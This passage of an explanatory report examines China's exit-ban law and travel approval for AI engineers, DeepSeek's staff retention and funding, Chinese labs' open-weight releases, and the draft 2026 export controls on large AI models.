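In March 2025, the engineer legally needs a valid passport and must not be under an exit ban. Article 12(5) already allows a ban on security grounds, but no such ban on an ordinary AI engineer is publicly known from this time. The other obstacles are known only from news reports. Local officials might advise against the trip, although their reported warnings were for leading entrepreneurs and researchers. If the engineer works at DeepSeek, High-Flyer might hold the passport, which would probably stop the trip without involving border officers.

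As of June 2026, the 2013 law has not changed, but the Manus bans have shown that the authorities will stop founders of a private AI company from leaving the country. Two State Council regulations from April also added exit bans as penalties for defying certain supply-chain and countersanctions measures. A conference talk is unlikely to trigger these penalties, and the reported approval requirement is the more likely obstacle. If agencies have selected the engineer, the trip needs their consent, and the engineer would miss the conference if they refused or took too long to respond.

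If the engineer went to the airport without consent, border officers would need a legal ground to refuse exit, such as a decision under Article 12(5). No public report shows that a missing approval automatically creates such a ground. The Globe and Mail's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) states that Beijing had reportedly prevented senior AI engineers from travelling, but the May report it links to describes restrictions and a need for approval, and does not establish that officials refused any particular trip.

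In October 2026, Order No. 841 is law. Under Article 3, the engineer must give a true reason for travelling, and immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check it. If the engineer tries to avoid awkward questions by falsely claiming to be going on holiday, officers may refuse exit for that alone.

A talk on published work should not meet the conditions of Article 4. Article 4 could apply if the engineer has already sent controlled technology to an American company and is flying out to help use it. If the engineer has broken no rule but knows a great deal about an unreleased model, a ministry would have to rely on Article 12(5) instead.

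So far, the approval requirement for selected staff and its extension to some executives' families are known only from news reports. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) also covered the extension, which would matter if the engineer were senior enough to be covered and wanted to bring a spouse to California. The lab may also refuse the trip after its own export-control check. If a ministry has imposed a ban and invoked the secrecy exception, the engineer may find out only when an airport officer refuses exit, and may never learn which article the ministry used.

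## What the controls mean for DeepSeek and similar labs

If the travel controls work as intended, DeepSeek will keep engineers who might otherwise have joined an American competitor. But the controls could backfire by leading talented people to avoid the company, or to leave China before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Commentators have predicted both outcomes, but there is little evidence yet of either.

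### Holding on to staff

American companies can pay more than most Chinese labs. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American companies were offering "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it was hardly surprising China wanted to stop people from leaving. An engineer who needs consent for every trip can't quietly fly to California for a job interview, let alone move there. Keeping engineers in China also keeps most of a lab's unpublished know-how there.

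Critics reply that the controls affect people who are still free to leave. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* argues that Chinese companies could become less attractive to specialists who want international careers, and that some may go abroad earlier to keep their options open. Bloomberg made a similar prediction in September 2026, according to InternetUA.

Restricting people according to the importance of their work makes this more likely. A doctoral student can still leave but can foresee that success at DeepSeek may end that freedom, so the best time to go is just before a promotion. Chinese researchers already abroad face a similar choice about returning. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home, but that the moves back "might be one way journeys".

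Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent. Nusca quotes the remark from an interview published earlier in May 2026, apparently before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement, so Ma was discussing retention in general, not judging that rule.

The two predictions are compatible, because controls can keep the engineers officials have already selected while driving away some of those who would have replaced them. DeepSeek would benefit at once but would notice the loss of recruits only after several years of hiring.

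### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the publications, citations and institutional affiliations of the 223 authors named on DeepSeek's five main technical papers. Zegart and Johnston could establish the career histories of 201, of whom 171 were at Chinese institutions at the time and 15 at American ones, according to Stanford's Hoover Institution, where Zegart works. More than half had never left China to study or work. Another 49 had held a research position in the United States, and 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year there, according to the pair's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

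These careers took shape before the first reports of travel controls at DeepSeek. Liang preferred to hire locally. In an interview quoted in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), he said of the people behind the earlier V2 model that "they are all local". The team included recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Deterring returnees would harm a lab that recruits this way less than one that depends on hiring from Google.

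In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers that added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2% a year earlier. Eighty (roughly 30%) had some American affiliation, up from 24%. There is no sign here that DeepSeek's staff became more inward-looking, although the two years are not exactly comparable because the update used a stricter rule for including authors.

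The studies also identify a "Key Team", which the update describes as the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. The Key Team in the 2025 study also had 31 members. If the definition was the same, these must be the same people, because everyone on all seven papers was also on all the earlier ones. That would suggest very good retention, but being listed as an author doesn't prove that someone still worked at DeepSeek. The company's V3 report credited people who had already left, with an asterisk next to their names.

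Only ten of the 31 have worked solely at Chinese institutions. The engineers officials would presumably select first are therefore more likely than their colleagues to have studied or worked abroad and to have friends and job contacts there.

Among researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them returned too. But they mostly returned when doing so did not seem to prevent them from leaving again. The update appeared weeks after Bloomberg's report on prior approval, far too soon for an author list to show whom the rule had deterred.

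### Moves between Chinese companies

Travel controls don't stop an engineer from joining a competitor in China. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to DeepSeek's V3, moved to the phone maker Xiaomi in late 2025 to lead its MiMo models. Xiaomi's models have since beaten DeepSeek's on several benchmarks, according to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

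This move keeps the knowledge in China and may even spread it in ways that are useful to the state. It is still a loss for DeepSeek, and the passports its parent company holds could not have prevented it.

DeepSeek reportedly tried to use a contract to keep its staff. In a four-hour virtual meeting in May 2026, Liang reportedly told potential investors that they must promise not to recruit DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to found competing companies. The account comes from a platform affiliated with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, and GMT Eight notes that nobody has independently verified it. The condition would make sense because Tencent, which became an investor, had reportedly just hired two important AI developers from ByteDance. The promise would not bind companies that did not invest, such as Xiaomi.

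The departures of several prominent researchers also reportedly contributed to DeepSeek's decision to raise outside money. A market valuation lets a company offer its engineers shares that they know are worth something, which is closer to Ma's carrot. Money and senior posts can also attract people from abroad. Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025 and made Yao its chief AI scientist. The travel advice became public that same year, but the first report of prior approval at private labs came after Yao's move.

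Junyang Lin, who had led Alibaba's Qwen research, left the company in March 2026 and founded an AI lab. Tencent reportedly invested $20 million in it. Alibaba thus lost a leading researcher to another lab in the industry that the travel controls are meant to protect.

### Conferences and visas

Missing a foreign conference is weak evidence of a travel restriction. On 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit that Liang did not attend, Zhejiang's Communist Party secretary held a symposium for local technology companies. DeepSeek did not attend that either, although it required no foreign travel. Trivium China guessed in *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) that the company had declined because it usually kept a low profile and needed computing power that provincial officials could not provide.

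US visas are a separate obstacle. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced that the US would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", and examine new applications from China more closely. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, added a second site in Mexico City to its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly because some researchers had trouble getting US visas.

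The destinations researchers miss can help separate these causes. If a lab's researchers stay away from San Diego but go to Singapore, American visas or Beijing's advice about the United States are more likely reasons. If they stop travelling abroad altogether, prior approval or passport custody becomes more plausible. Even then, the team may have been too busy to travel, so the best evidence would be a refused application or an account from the researcher.

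Labs can also publish abroad without sending their researchers. In July 2025 a paper by DeepSeek staff and academic colleagues won a best-paper award in Vienna at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In September *Nature* published a paper on R1, to which the team had added technical detail after questions from peer reviewers.

Travel controls would probably harm meetings on AI safety more than ordinary research. A researcher may describe a worrying test result in person long before the lab agrees to publish it, and the people who know of such results are likely to be among those who need permission to travel.

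### The release record

DeepSeek continued to publish after it began restricting staff in early 2025, releasing its V3.2 paper that December and its V4 paper in April 2026. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang also promised investors in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models.

Moonshot went further in July 2026, when it released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, along with a technical report and software it had used for training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* describes one of these tools, MoonEP, which keeps data moving efficiently between chips when some parts of the model are much busier than others. The report also includes ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributed. A competitor might once have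 had to hire an engineer to learn some of this. Moonshot's Kimi website also presents the earlier K2 Thinking model as open-source.

Alibaba's record is more mixed. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, but kept the weights closed.

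*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this closed release with earlier Qwen flagships. But Alibaba had also kept the weights of some earlier flagships closed, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, before the first news of the travel advice, and Qwen3-Max that September.

Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep a model closed. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan for Alibaba to take a share of the revenue that large companies earn with its next open-weight model. Charging for access is easier when customers cannot download the model.

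These releases do not suggest that travel controls have made the labs publish less. If publication did slow, a shortage of chips could easily be the reason instead. The Information reported in June 2025 that American export controls had stalled DeepSeek's progress, and a lab with too few chips has fewer models to release.

### The first official limits on releases

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that could apply to the models themselves. In Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry listed 23 AI technologies they wanted to add to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by early December.

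One part of the controls, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. A sale like that of Manus is an example of the last case.

The proposed restrictions would cover a large model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or its capability ranked in the global top ten. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, took these thresholds from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

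Exporting a restricted technology would require a licence, but the commerce ministry told reporters it would offer easy terms for several kinds of export. The table combines the ministry's answers with Stan's account of the ban on some models.

| What the lab does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Uses technology already open-sourced or published | No control |
| Lets foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or an interface for other software | No control |
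| Open-sources restricted AI technology | Near-automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Export licence |
| Exports a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive official class | Ban |

Under these terms, a lab could still open-source most large models, but it would have to ask first. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately commented.

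The word "rights" is odd because the announcement calls for companies to register, without making them wait for consent. Either the word is loose, or registration already works as approval in practice, as the duty to report trips does for some state employees.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max a month after the announcement, so caution about the new rules may have contributed to its decision not to release the weights. But commercial motives explain the decision better, because two competitors had apparently cleared the process within a week.

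The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. The draft fits that conclusion well, since the ministry has created a review step but promises to approve nearly everyone for now.

The draft could also affect individual engineers, because it would make it easier to find the breach that Article 4 of Order No. 841 requires. Once large models are in the catalogue, an engineer who gives an American company the design of an unreleased model may well be committing such a breach. The interim registration rule is narrower, because the three kinds of deal it names do not include explaining a method in conversation.

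### Free models, restricted people

A state can reasonably let a lab publish its model weights while requiring its engineers to get permission to travel. After publishing the weights, DeepSeek still has them and the team that can build the next model. When an engineer leaves, DeepSeek loses that person's work, and a competitor may gain unpublished know-how. Nobody can review an engineer's conversations in advance, as the lab can with a paper.

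Open releases also bring benefits, because foreign developers test the models, build products on them and become used to Chinese technology. Thorbecke describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that have turned to these models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. Their dependence gives Beijing some influence, which it would lose if it closed all the models.

This calculation changes if the model itself is dangerous in the wrong hands. The draft would ban exports of AI techniques for generating malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also ban exports of agents that serve national defence or core government affairs. It would make no sense to restrict staff travel to protect such technology while publishing the technology itself.

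It would also change if Chinese labs took the lead. Competitors with better models learn relatively little from a weaker one, but a leading lab would give away its advantage by sharing its model. Under the proposed top-ten threshold, more Chinese models would need licences as they rose in the rankings. China would probably tighten both sets of controls, because the weights and the people who made them would be worth more to foreigners.

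### The state as an investor

The state has also become a part-owner of DeepSeek. High-Flyer had financed the company alone until 2026. DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June and raised $7 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Fan and Li. The investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of the vehicles Beijing uses to support the sector.

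Fan and Li do not give the size of the fund's stake or mention a board seat, a veto or any special right to information. Even a small stake can come with such rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. But an investment can also come with little more than a share of the profits, so the fund's investment alone does not show that officials direct DeepSeek's research or its travel policy.

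Officials already had considerable power over the company through investor screening, travel approval and the threat of exit bans. A shareholding might also let them see its budgets, research plans and key staff, which would help officials decide whose knowledge is important enough to restrict.

Funding from Chinese investors also gives Liang less reason to seek investors in California. DeepSeek reportedly raised another $15 billion from Tencent and CATL in October, as Stan noted in the article on export registration.

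Fundraising can also lead to leaks, though. In July DeepSeek suspended its second round, partly because Liang was frustrated that comments made to investors during the first had spread online. A transcript attributed to Liang, which Bloomberg has not verified, covers the reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States. If the transcript is genuine, sensitive information about DeepSeek leaked through an investor meeting, which no travel control would have prevented.

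The company has begun preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, it would normally have to name its main shareholders and disclose any special rights they hold, and it might have to explain whether restrictions on key staff pose a risk to the business.
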